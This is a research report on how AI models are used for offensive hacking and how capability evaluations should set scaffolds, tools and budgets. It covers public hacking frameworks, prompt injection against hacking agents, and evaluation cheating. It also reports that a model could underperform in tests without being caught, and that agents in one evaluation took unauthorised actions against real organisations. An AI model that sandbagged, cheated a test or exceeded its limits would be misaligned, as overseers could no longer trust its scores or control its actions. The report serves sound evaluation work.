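The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run, and the researchers estimated that a professional would cost $60 an hour. The $18 doesn't include the time of the researcher who watched every session and could stop the agent. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked, so the study doesn't show whether ARTEMIS could have avoided detection.

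### AISI's search of its own cloud

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise that compared three ways of using models on a copy of AISI's research platform. The imagined attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. In the first method, a coding agent reviewed the source code; in the second, an autonomous agent probed the running system; and in the third, a security researcher directed a model and approved each action.

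Reviewing the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws. Many of those reports were exaggerated or described problems that another part of the system already prevented. AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort through them, and the method ended up taking more human time than either of the others.

Both methods that used the running system found a real and unexpected weakness. An ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other users' work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the weakness. One model found the attack for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI has since fixed the problem.

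A report from the running system came with evidence, because the agent had either reached the forbidden data or failed to. A crash gives an agent looking for memory errors the same advantage. XBOW's tests of Mythos Preview also showed the value of access to a live system. But AISI doesn't report an error rate for each method, and it didn't test a team against a lone agent.

The platform had the same monitoring as AISI's real platform. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain other users' credentials.

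## Publicly available hacking frameworks and what they give a user

Anyone can download free software that turns a language model into a hacking agent. The developers mostly say it is for authorised security testing, but it can run without permission from the target system's owner. In 2026 an attacker may not need specialised software. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, used an ordinary coding agent to solve hacking exercises that almost nobody had completed in their earlier trial with human participants. A test that gives a model less help than these tools provide will underestimate what an unskilled attacker could do with it.

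### The public stock

In a literature survey, He and colleagues found 81 papers on AI penetration testing: 2 from 2023, 13 from 2024, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026. General-purpose attack systems are the largest group, with 36 papers according to the survey's text and 34 in its table. At least 15 of them are multi-agent. Deng and colleagues used a narrower definition and counted 28 systems published between 2023 and 2025.

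These figures count papers, not working software. He and colleagues required the full text of a paper to be public, but not the code, and two of the 81 papers they included describe systems without a language model. Literature searches can also miss tools that developers release without a paper. Nobody seems to have reliably counted the frameworks that a stranger could download and get working.

The public tools fall into a few broad types. The oldest are assistants, which advise a person who then runs the commands. PentestGPT, made public in 2023, started out as an assistant meant to help a human tester plan an attack and keep track of what had already happened.

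Agent frameworks run the commands themselves. One is Cybersecurity AI (CAI), from the Spanish company Alias Robotics. *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in April 2025 as a free research framework intended to bring advanced security testing to smaller organisations. The paper reports that people who weren't security professionals used it to find real flaws, with severity scores of 4.3 to 7.5 out of 10, at rates comparable to those of experts. The company ran this exercise itself, but it addresses what an unskilled user can do, which most tests of frameworks don't cover.

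Other projects are mainly tool servers, which connect a model to existing security programs. In September 2025, The Hacker News (2025) described HexStrike AI, then new, as an open-source platform with dozens of specialised agents and links to more than 150 such programs. Its stated purpose is to speed up authorised attack simulations, bug-bounty work and capture-the-flag contests, but criminals were already claiming on forums that they had used it against newly disclosed flaws.

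General coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, also belong on the list, although their developers built them for programming.

There is an ordinary commercial reason for this activity. According to figures that Peng and colleagues cite, a thorough manual penetration test costs between $2,500 and $50,000, and the world is short of about 2.8 million security workers. A cheap automatic tester would be very useful to a small company that can't afford a professional.

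### What a tool server changes

Before a common standard existed, the developers of each framework had to write their own connection to every program they wanted a model to use. Connecting 10 frameworks to 150 programs this way would take 1,500 connections. With a standard such as MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024, each framework and each program needs only one connection, for a total of 160. Once someone has published an MCP server for a program, everyone else can use it.

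The model also gets a list of operations with named settings to fill in. This should be most helpful for models that choose the right tool but get its options wrong, a common error in *KaliBench*.

Tool servers mostly save work, and they help most when users couldn't have done that work themselves. The gain is easy to overstate because many of the underlying programs were already free, and a capable model can run them from a terminal. A server with 150 tools isn't necessarily much better than one with 30, since a similar expansion made almost no difference to CyberStrikeAI in tests by Peng and colleagues.

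Some developers also use tool servers to make do with weaker models. *PentestChain* (2026) describes a system that stores the logic of an attack in a fixed map, so that a free or locally run model is good enough to operate it. As in Incalmo, ordinary software handles the parts a weak model gets wrong. The developers report a measured cost of zero dollars, which can't include the user's time or the computer that runs a local model, and which doesn't measure whether the attacks work.

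Public hacking agents also put their users at risk, because they read text from the systems they attack, and that text can contain hidden instructions. Two researchers quoted by The Hacker News, one from Alias Robotics, warned that a target could use this to take over an agent and get into the tester's computer. Unskilled attackers would probably be the least likely to notice.

The supply of tool servers is growing quickly. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. These tools cover every field, from calendars to payments, so the number of hacking tools must be far smaller. The share of new servers with clear signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. If a coding agent can write the server that connects it to a hacking tool, a shortage of ready-made servers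 is less of an obstacle.

### How many people use them

GitHub popularity figures are hard to interpret. HexStrike AI had 6,161 stars and 1,390 forks by January 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects. A star is closer to a bookmark than a sign of use, and a fork is a copy of the code that its owner may never run.

Stein points out that download counts measure installations, not how often agents call a tool. A developer who sets up a new virtual machine every day could add hundreds of downloads in a year, while someone who uses a server hosted elsewhere adds none. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records, and thinks the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out.

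CAI provides better evidence of use, because it sends records of its sessions to Alias Robotics unless the user opts out. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) counts 230,935 sessions between March 2025 and May 2026, from 16,768 internet addresses in 123 countries. The company's named team accounted for only 6,286 of them, so most of the activity seems to have come from outside the company.

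The number of people involved is much less clear. One person can use several addresses, and several people can share one. About 68,000 sessions ran under administrator or unidentified accounts, which Mayoral-Vilches says typically belong to test machines and automatic processes. The geographic data placed 12,730 addresses at one point in Vitoria-Gasteiz, the company's home city. Mayoral-Vilches treats this as an artefact and leaves it off the map, but it equals about three-quarters of all the addresses. The opt-out probably biases the count downward, since a careful criminal would have good reason to use it.

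In the records, keyword rules classed 36.4% of users' messages as offensive and 4.4% as defensive. Only about 0.7% of the classified web addresses belonged to hacking exercises or training sites, while many of the others belonged to private networks, banks, telecom companies and governments. The users were not necessarily criminals, because professional testers attack real systems with permission. The figures also don't show how often users' attempts succeeded. Alias Robotics shares the records only with partners and customers, so most outsiders can't check the figures.

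The free framework was often only part of what people used. About 41% of the calls went to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and another 17% to Alias Robotics' own models. CAI's abilities therefore depend heavily on models whose developers can monitor, restrict or withdraw them.

Two other sources suggest that only a minority of hobbyists and competitors were still using autonomous agents. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) surveyed 29 people who had tried an Austrian hacking competition, and about three of them used autonomous agents. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports that 120 of 1,078 teams used agentic AI in a much larger contest run by the training company Hack The Box. Both groups chose to enter a hacking contest, so they are a poor guide to criminals.

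### Whether the tools help beginners

Hack The Box found that experienced teams were more productive with AI agents, while less skilled teams that used them did worse than similar teams that didn't. This suggests that these tools don't make just anyone a capable hacker. However, the teams chose whether to use AI, and weak teams that expected to struggle may have been more likely to try it, so the AI may not have caused their poor results.

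Schachner and Wachter followed one beginner as she used CAI on competition challenges over almost a year. She was an undergraduate with about six years' experience of running computer systems but none of hacking. The framework gave her an overview and some structure, and she tried many strategies while spending little time on each. She co-wrote the study, and her co-author already knew CAI's developers. The study illustrates how a beginner might work with such a tool, but one person's experience isn't enough to establish how much it helps beginners in general.

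RAND's randomised trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), is much stronger evidence. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned it to find out how much AI helps attackers who aren't experts. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three chains of attack involving network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half the participants could use leading AI models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI.

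The researchers mostly couldn't detect any benefit from access to AI. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. However, the trial's estimates were generally not statistically significant. If about half the participants were novices, only about 40 novices would have had AI access and 40 would not. With a completion rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference would be about 11 points, so an 18-point gap could easily be chance, but the trial was also too small to rule out a fairly large benefit.

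AI helped novices most with the early questions in each chain, which suggests that it was more useful for starting a chain than for completing it. Refusals also hindered people with AI access. Half of them had at least one request refused, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times.

RAND then gave the same challenges to an AI agent, Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved each challenge in less than an hour, for a total of under $20 in model fees. Human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

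This is a striking change, but the retest included no novices. RAND's researchers typed the prompts, and they would have recognised a stuck process more easily than a beginner. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That seems likely, given how little they contributed. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a separate attacker who relied on vague prompts to stock coding agents. A new trial with beginners would still be worth running, especially after the Hack The Box result.

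The comparison also changed both the models and how they were used. Participants in the trial used 2025 models mostly as chatbots, while the retest used 2026 models inside an agent. Sperisen and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from the newer models and how much from letting them run commands. To separate the two, they would also have needed to run the older models in an agent and give people the newer ones as chatbots.

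One of the runs was also contaminated, because a model found a system that a different model had already partly broken into and used that progress to save time and money. At least one result was therefore easier to get than it should have been. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about real systems whose owners have only partly cleaned up after an attack.

Sperisen and colleagues think exercises like these are close to saturation and call for tests with active defenders, who can notice an attack and respond. Such tests cost more to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes an early example, in which CAI agents attacked and defended in 23 matches. Attackers gained initial access 28.3% of the time, while defenders patched flaws 54.3% of the time. However, defenders patched flaws while keeping their services running in only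 23.9% of cases, and kept out every intruder in 15.2%. By those stricter measures, they had no significant advantage. A study could therefore make either side look stronger by choosing what counts as a successful defence.

### The case for a public baseline

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what an unskilled person could do with a particular model. That person can use any public scaffold that they are able to install and afford. The evaluator's estimate should therefore be at least

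public baseline = the highest success rate among the available public scaffolds

with the same model, tasks and budget. If the evaluator uses something worse, the score will be too low, however carefully they run the test. RAND's own results illustrate the danger. Anyone who had relied on its trial of chatbots in early 2026 would have concluded that the harder challenges were out of reach for beginners, when a coding agent could soon do them for a few dollars.

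Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) likewise warns that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". Booz Allen is a consultancy that works on cyber defence, so it benefits when people take the threat seriously. But the argument holds as long as a better setup is public and the people in question can use it.

Many public frameworks perform worse than a plain coding agent, so fame is not a good reason to pick one, and more agents and tools may not raise the score. The baseline still holds because coding agents are public too. If Claude Code beats every specialised framework on a set of tasks, it is the baseline for those tasks.

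A more serious problem is that a beginner won't know which scaffold is best. Someone who chose PentestGPT over CTFSOLVER in Peng and colleagues' comparison would have had a much weaker agent. The baseline estimates what a beginner could achieve after choosing well, perhaps on someone else's advice, and the average beginner may do considerably worse. But when many people attempt a serious attack and only one attempt needs to succeed, the better-informed users matter more.

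Choosing the highest score also favours lucky systems. If 15 scaffolds were equally good and each score had a random error of about 4 points, the highest score would be around 7 points too high. Testing the winner again on new tasks would remove most of this overestimate.

Public tools change so often that any baseline is soon out of date, but some change faster than others. HexStrike AI's code hadn't changed for over two months when Ecosyste.ms checked it in January 2026. CAI split into free and paid editions in the summer of 2025, and Schachner and Wachter describe the free one as equivalent to the version from before the split. Meanwhile, commercial coding agents and the models inside them have improved quickly.

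An old baseline will also usually understate what an attacker can do, because published code tends to remain available and new scaffolds add to the attacker's options without removing the old ones. The main exception is that an attacker may be able to do less than before if a developer withdraws a model or makes its safeguards harder to get around. This doesn't apply to open-weight models.

The best private systems are probably stronger than the public ones. Alias Robotics charges for extra features, and companies such as XBOW keep their platforms private. A government or a well-funded criminal group could build something similar. Tests with public frameworks therefore give a minimum estimate of what a model can do, and a low score would be poor evidence that the model is safe in the hands of a skilled team. The score is better evidence of what people who can't build their own tools could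 do with the model.

Even for those people, it matters whether they lack skill or money. RAND's agent required hardly any skill from its user, but it ran on strong commercial models. *PentestChain* uses weaker models to try to remove that cost. An attacker with $20 and no expertise may be able to do far more than one who has to rely on a free model, so a single baseline can't represent both.

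## How cyber capability assessments should set tools, structure and budget

An evaluator can't test every agent someone might build around a model, so the choice of tools, structure and budget should depend on what the result is for. A simple, fixed agent is enough for tracking progress, but deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous model calls for a stronger agent and a larger budget. Published assessments still tend to use simple agents, and most guidance recommending more than that is voluntary.

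### What evaluators do now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks progress with a suite of short, self-contained hacking tasks. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI uses a model's success rates to calculate its time horizon, the length of task, measured in expert time, that the model completes with a given probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes at an 80% probability of success.

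The models work in a simple scaffold with at most 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with the 100 million AISI allows on its simulated networks. AISI accepts that these limits understate what the models can do, because it wants to compare new models with old ones under the same conditions. It also needs the token cap because, without it, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons.

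In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of less than threefold. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

Fixed conditions give a fair trend only if they limit all models about equally, and they probably don't. AISI found that recent models gain the most from extra tokens on its simulated networks, so a fixed token cap should make progress look slower than it is. The suite also has too few hard tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the cap. Adding longer tasks would be better than lowering the cap, which would spread the scores out again but make the test mostly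 measure how efficiently a model uses tokens.

Developers describe their own tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers four cyber tests of Mythos 5.1, all with its safeguards off. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the model had 300 turns per attempt. In half the attempts, the scaffold prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early, which raised its average from 11.8 to 12.6 of the benchmark's 16 stages. On ExploitGym, the model had two or six hours for each flaw.

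Anthropic ran ExploitBench in the scaffold supplied by the benchmark's creators, not in one built for Claude. This makes Claude's score easier to compare with other models' scores but may lower it. GPT-5.5, for example, got further in OpenAI's own coding agent than in the benchmark's basic loop.

All four tests concern flaws in individual programs. None of their descriptions mentions sub-agents, although the same card has a section on teams of agents for programming. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 was broader. It included CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-step attacks, and AISI's tests on simulated networks.

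OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives even less detail about the setup. It explains why the company decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal

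OpenAI combined benchmarks with tests by experts, in which Astra built working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. The company says Astra can do such things "with the right tools and access". But the announcement doesn't specify the tools, the budget or whether Astra worked alone.

These details matter because another evaluator got a different result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Irregular's targets may have been harder, or OpenAI's experts may have given the model better tools or more time. The two setups are not described fully enough to tell which.

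### What the rules require

The most specific rule is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out one way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also match how people are likely to use the model, including equivalent scaffolds and tools.

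The Code lists scaffolds, tools, prompts, fine-tuning and the computing power used during the test as things a developer could adjust, but it doesn't prescribe a setup, so the developer has to decide which attackers are relevant. If the concern is an unskilled person with $20 and a coding agent, the developer can test the model in that coding agent. If the concern is a criminal group with its own programmers, the developer needs programmers who can build what such a group would build.

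The Code also says evaluators should have enough computing for long runs, parallel runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to find bugs or refusals that lower the scores. It says they should be able to test the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and it suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The Code allows lighter tests during development, so developers can run those often and thorough ones occasionally.

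The Code is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show compliance with the Act in other ways. A developer that hasn't signed the Code doesn't have to match misusers' resources in the way the Code describes, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements. The *Overview* also says that the Commission's enforcement powers would start on 2 August 2026.

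Anthropic's framework for complying with the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI has two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still needs people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model can carry out operations on its own, develop new attack capabilities and adapt to keep its access. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but says the model is getting closer to Tier 2. The four tests in the system card only partly measure the difference between the tiers, because none requires a model to run a complete operation.

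US guidance is voluntary too. The US government's centre for AI standards, CAISI, which is part of NIST, asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, a public response, the draft treats the scaffold as a test setting and covers limits on tokens, time and cost, as well as when to stop an open-ended task. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), an international guide, excludes tests of agents. For scaffold design, it refers evaluators to the NIST draft and an example protocol from METR.

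Disclosure is the easiest part of this guidance to check. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared eight developers' published information with the Code's rule on elicitation. It noted, for example, that Anthropic had reported using flexible token limits in its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How far a small budget can improve an agent

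In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei and colleagues limited the computing used to improve an agent to eight hours, which cost less than $36. The agent used a model with 32 billion parameters, and they compared five methods of improving it on InterCode CTF. After removing ten faulty tasks, they used 54 tasks to develop the agent and 36 to test it.

| Method | What the attacker changes | What eight chip-hours allow |
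|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Number of attempts at each task | 33 attempts of up to 20 rounds |
| Longer attempts | Number of rounds in each attempt | 5 attempts of up to 50 rounds |
| Prompt refinement | Advice in the prompt, based on earlier failures | 15 attempts |
| Self-training | The model, using records of its own successes | One training run and up to 3 attempts |
| Workflow refinement | The scaffold's code, which the model rewrites | About 3 rewrites |

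Without these changes, the agent solved 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds. The best method, prompt refinement, raised this to over 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%. After each failure, the model wrote a short note about what to stop doing and what to try next, and the scaffold added the note to the next prompt. This took only one extra model call per attempt.

Wei and colleagues trained the model on just 33 of its own successful runs, and it improved on tasks it hadn't seen. But when they trained it for twice as long, its attempts became more alike, so giving it more attempts at a task helped less.

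Prompt refinement and repeated attempts work only on targets that the attacker can reset. On other targets, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand or give it more rounds. Extra rounds stopped helping at 40, partly because the agent got stuck repeating the same command. Self-training and workflow refinement used most of the budget because the attacker first had to collect practice tasks and test each new version on them. A low score on a target that allows only one attempt could therefore be accurate for that target but greatly understate the risk to software that an attacker can copy and attack repeatedly.

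The 40% figure compares one ordinary attempt with the best of up to 15 refined ones, so part of the gain comes from trying more often. But prompt refinement also beat the same number of ordinary attempts, so learning from failures did help. The published confidence intervals account for chance variation in the agent's attempts but not in the choice of tasks. With only 36 tasks, that choice could shift the result by up to about 13 percentage points either way.

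Wei and colleagues didn't test teams or extra tools, and they didn't allow outside help. A real attacker could add a web browser or rewrite the prompts by hand, so the study doesn't establish the maximum capability of even this fairly old model.

They recommend, at a minimum, increasing the number of attempts and rounds until success stops rising, and showing that it has stopped. Earlier assessments had rarely done this. OpenAI tested o3 with up to 12 attempts and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 30, but neither varied the number of rounds. On AISI's simulated networks, success was still rising at 100 million tokens, so reaching the plateau may cost too much. In that case, the evaluator can at least report how quickly success was rising when the budget ran out.

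### A test plan

No single setup suits every purpose, but three cover most of what an evaluator needs.

| Purpose | Agent | Tools | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking progress between models | A simple lone agent that never changes | A fixed basic set | A fixed cap |
| Estimating what an unskilled attacker could do | The best public agent | Whatever is public | What such a person could afford |
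| Deciding whether to release a model that may be dangerous | The best agent that specialists can build | Anything the relevant attackers could obtain or build | Increased until success stops rising |

The first setup is cheap enough to use on every model. The second gives a minimum estimate of the risk, since anyone could copy it. The third is slow and expensive, so it makes sense only when results from the first two suggest that a model is close to a dangerous level, or when a mistake would have very serious consequences.

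For the third setup, the evaluator has to search for a good combination of tools and structure. Suppose there are five models and four structures: a lone agent, a lone agent that restarts with notes, several separate agents, and a planner-led team. There are also four sets of tools, ranging from a plain terminal to a custom toolkit, and three budgets. Testing every combination would take

5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 240 conditions

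With 40 tasks and five attempts at each, this comes to 48,000 runs. If the budgets are $1, $4 and $16 per run and the agents spend their full budgets, the total cost is $336,000.

The simplest way to save money is to run agents only at the largest budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of attacking and defending agents, counts a challenge as solved at a given budget if the agent spent no more than that amount on it. A single run with a $16 limit can therefore also be used to determine whether the agent would have succeeded with $1 or $4. This cuts the 240 conditions to 80 but reduces the cost by only 24%, because the $16 runs account for most of it. The method also assumes that an agent works the same way whatever its limit. A planner that knows it has only $1 might start fewer sub-agents, so the evaluator should test a few of the smaller budgets directly.

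Assessors could instead start from one standard setup and change one thing at a time, which would take only 11 of the 80 conditions. But some changes help only in combination. For example, a test that varied the structure only with DeepSeek would not have shown that XBow-Competition delegates tasks when it runs on Claude Opus 4.6.

Successive halving, a standard search method, keeps more of the combinations under consideration. For each model, the evaluator gives all 16 combinations of structure and tools ten runs, each on a different task. The best eight get 20 more runs each, the best four of those get 40 more, and the last two get 80 more. Each round takes 160 runs, so each model needs 640 runs instead of 3,200. The evaluator then tests the winner and the simple agent on 40 new tasks, because luck probably raised the winner's score during the search.

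| Plan | Runs | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 240 conditions | 48,000 | $336,000 |
| Largest budget only | 16,000 | $256,000 |
| Successive halving | 3,200 | $51,200 |
| Successive halving and a test on new tasks | 5,200 | $83,200 |

With only ten runs each, a setup that succeeds 30% of the time will beat one that succeeds 50% of the time about one time in eight. But the better setup is eliminated in the first round only if at least eight others match or beat it, which is much less likely. When two setups are nearly equal, the search may pick the worse one, but the loss in performance is small.

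The results of such a search are uneven, because some setups attempt many more tasks than others. A statistical model can help by estimating both the difficulty of each task and the quality of each agent. In its report AI 800-3, NIST tested this approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use a statistical model.

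The tasks also need to leave room for improvement. Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 98% of its attempts on Anthropic's test of known Firefox flaws, so a better scaffold could hardly raise its score. Epoch AI found that nearly saturated benchmarks had made it hard to see how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Newer benchmarks made the gap clear. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new set of 20 more recent flaws.

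Once the search has found a good setup, specialists can read the failed runs and fix whatever stopped the agent. Irregular's scoring system can help them decide what to fix by rating each step of an attack separately for skills such as reconnaissance, exploit development and avoiding detection. In one example, based on the methods of a Russian espionage group, the hardest step was moving to a second machine, which scored 3.4. Planning the whole operation added 0.84 to a total of 5.4. An agent that fails to move to the second machine probably needs better tools or more skill, while one that can do every step separately but never finishes the attack may need a better planner.

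### Setups that nobody has tested

Even a thorough search leaves out private tools, scaffolds nobody has invented yet and attackers with more money. Evaluators can allow for these with a safety margin by acting before the measured score reaches the level that worries them.

The Code calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" in a related case, when a developer argues that a new model is as safe as an older one, but it doesn't specify a width. One way to choose it is to use the gains that better scaffolds have produced in the past. In one of the larger gains measured so far, PentestGPT v2 multiplied the odds of success on web challenges by 4.8 compared with a simple agent. If a better scaffold could do the same again, a measured success rate of 17% could become 50%, so an evaluator who would be alarmed by 50% should act at 17%.

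A score of zero needs a margin too. If an agent fails all of 20 independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, the usual 95% upper limit. Multiplying the odds by 4.8 raises that limit to 44%. The agent would have to fail about 130 runs in a row to bring the raised limit below 10%.

These figures are deliberately pessimistic because they combine an unlucky test with an unusually large improvement. The 4.8 also comes from a single comparison, which the developers of the better system ran on fairly small targets. Retesting old models with the best current scaffolds would give a more reliable margin, because it would show how much the original assessments underestimated those models.

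A developer can act before its tests are complete, as OpenAI did with Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. By September, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for proof, the model would have had weaker protection in the meantime.

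A margin for better scaffolds doesn't cover a model that deliberately underperforms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform in tests without being caught. This doesn't mean it does so on its own initiative. But if a model did hide its abilities, more tokens and better tools might not reveal them.

Some skills are also missing from most tests. Irregular's scoring system includes deceiving people and staying hidden, while the exploit benchmarks in Anthropic's September card require neither. In Irregular's tests of single skills, Astra scored 100% on both simulated network attacks and vulnerability research, but only 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. An assessment based only on exploits would have missed this weakness and would also miss any sudden improvement in evasion.

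### The case for simpler tests

The most obvious objection is cost, since the $83,200 plan is affordable for a company that trains leading models but not for most university groups. Simulated networks can cost more. At about $85 for a run of 100 million tokens, ten attempts in each of the 240 conditions would cost $204,000 for a single network. Skilled staff may be an even tighter limit, because building a strong custom agent can take weeks and the developer may be in a hurry to release the model. These are good reasons to reserve the full effort for a few important decisions.

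Custom agents also make scores harder to compare. If one company spends a month on its scaffold and another spends a day, their results are weak evidence of which model is more capable. Evaluators can solve this problem by reporting the fixed simple agent's score alongside the custom agent's.

A more troubling objection is that a strong custom effort creates a working attack system. Someone could steal it, and publishing it would help attackers directly. The evaluator can keep the system private and publish only the scores and a general description, but then outsiders can't check the work. Giving independent evaluators confidential access is a reasonable compromise. The Code already requires developers to use outside evaluators in most cases, with an exception if they can't find qualified ones.

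Finally, a high score may reflect the evaluator's engineering more than the model. Wei and colleagues excluded outside help partly because it obscures how much the model itself contributes to the risk. The best way to tell is to run an older model in the same custom agent. If it does nearly as well, as even small, older models did with Incalmo's tools, most of the danger comes from the agent, and restricting the new model would achieve little. If only the new model succeeds, the case for restricting it is much stronger.

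Weak engineering is the greater danger when developers test their own models, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason not to look too hard for dangerous abilities. Requiring it to test with an agent at least as good as the best public one would limit how much it could benefit from a poor test.

### Containment and invalid scores

Stronger agents with more tools can also do more damage if a test goes wrong. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and had no live monitoring designed for the test. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits.

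AISI now plans to restrict internet access, monitor tests as they run and check that each task has a legitimate solution. Accidental access is also a risk. Anthropic reported four incidents in which a partner's tests were connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

The AISI incident also meant that the runs could no longer count as independent attempts. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them, so agents that were supposed to be tested separately had become a kind of unplanned team.

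More ordinary cheating can also raise a score. CAISI recommends reading the records of each run, closing loopholes in the tasks and stating which tools and actions are allowed. Reading every record by hand is impractical in a test with thousands of runs, so CAISI built an AI tool to search its old records for cheating. Automatic checks can also be unreliable. In Anthropic's ExploitGym test, the same model carried out each attack and judged whether it had used the intended flaw, so it could make the same mistake in both roles.

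Evaluators should also decide before a test whether to count a run with cheating as a failure or repeat it. Suppose two agents each solve 40 of 100 tasks honestly, and one of them also cheats on 20 others. Both score 40% if cheating counts as failure, but the cheating agent scores 50% if evaluators drop those 20 tasks from its total.
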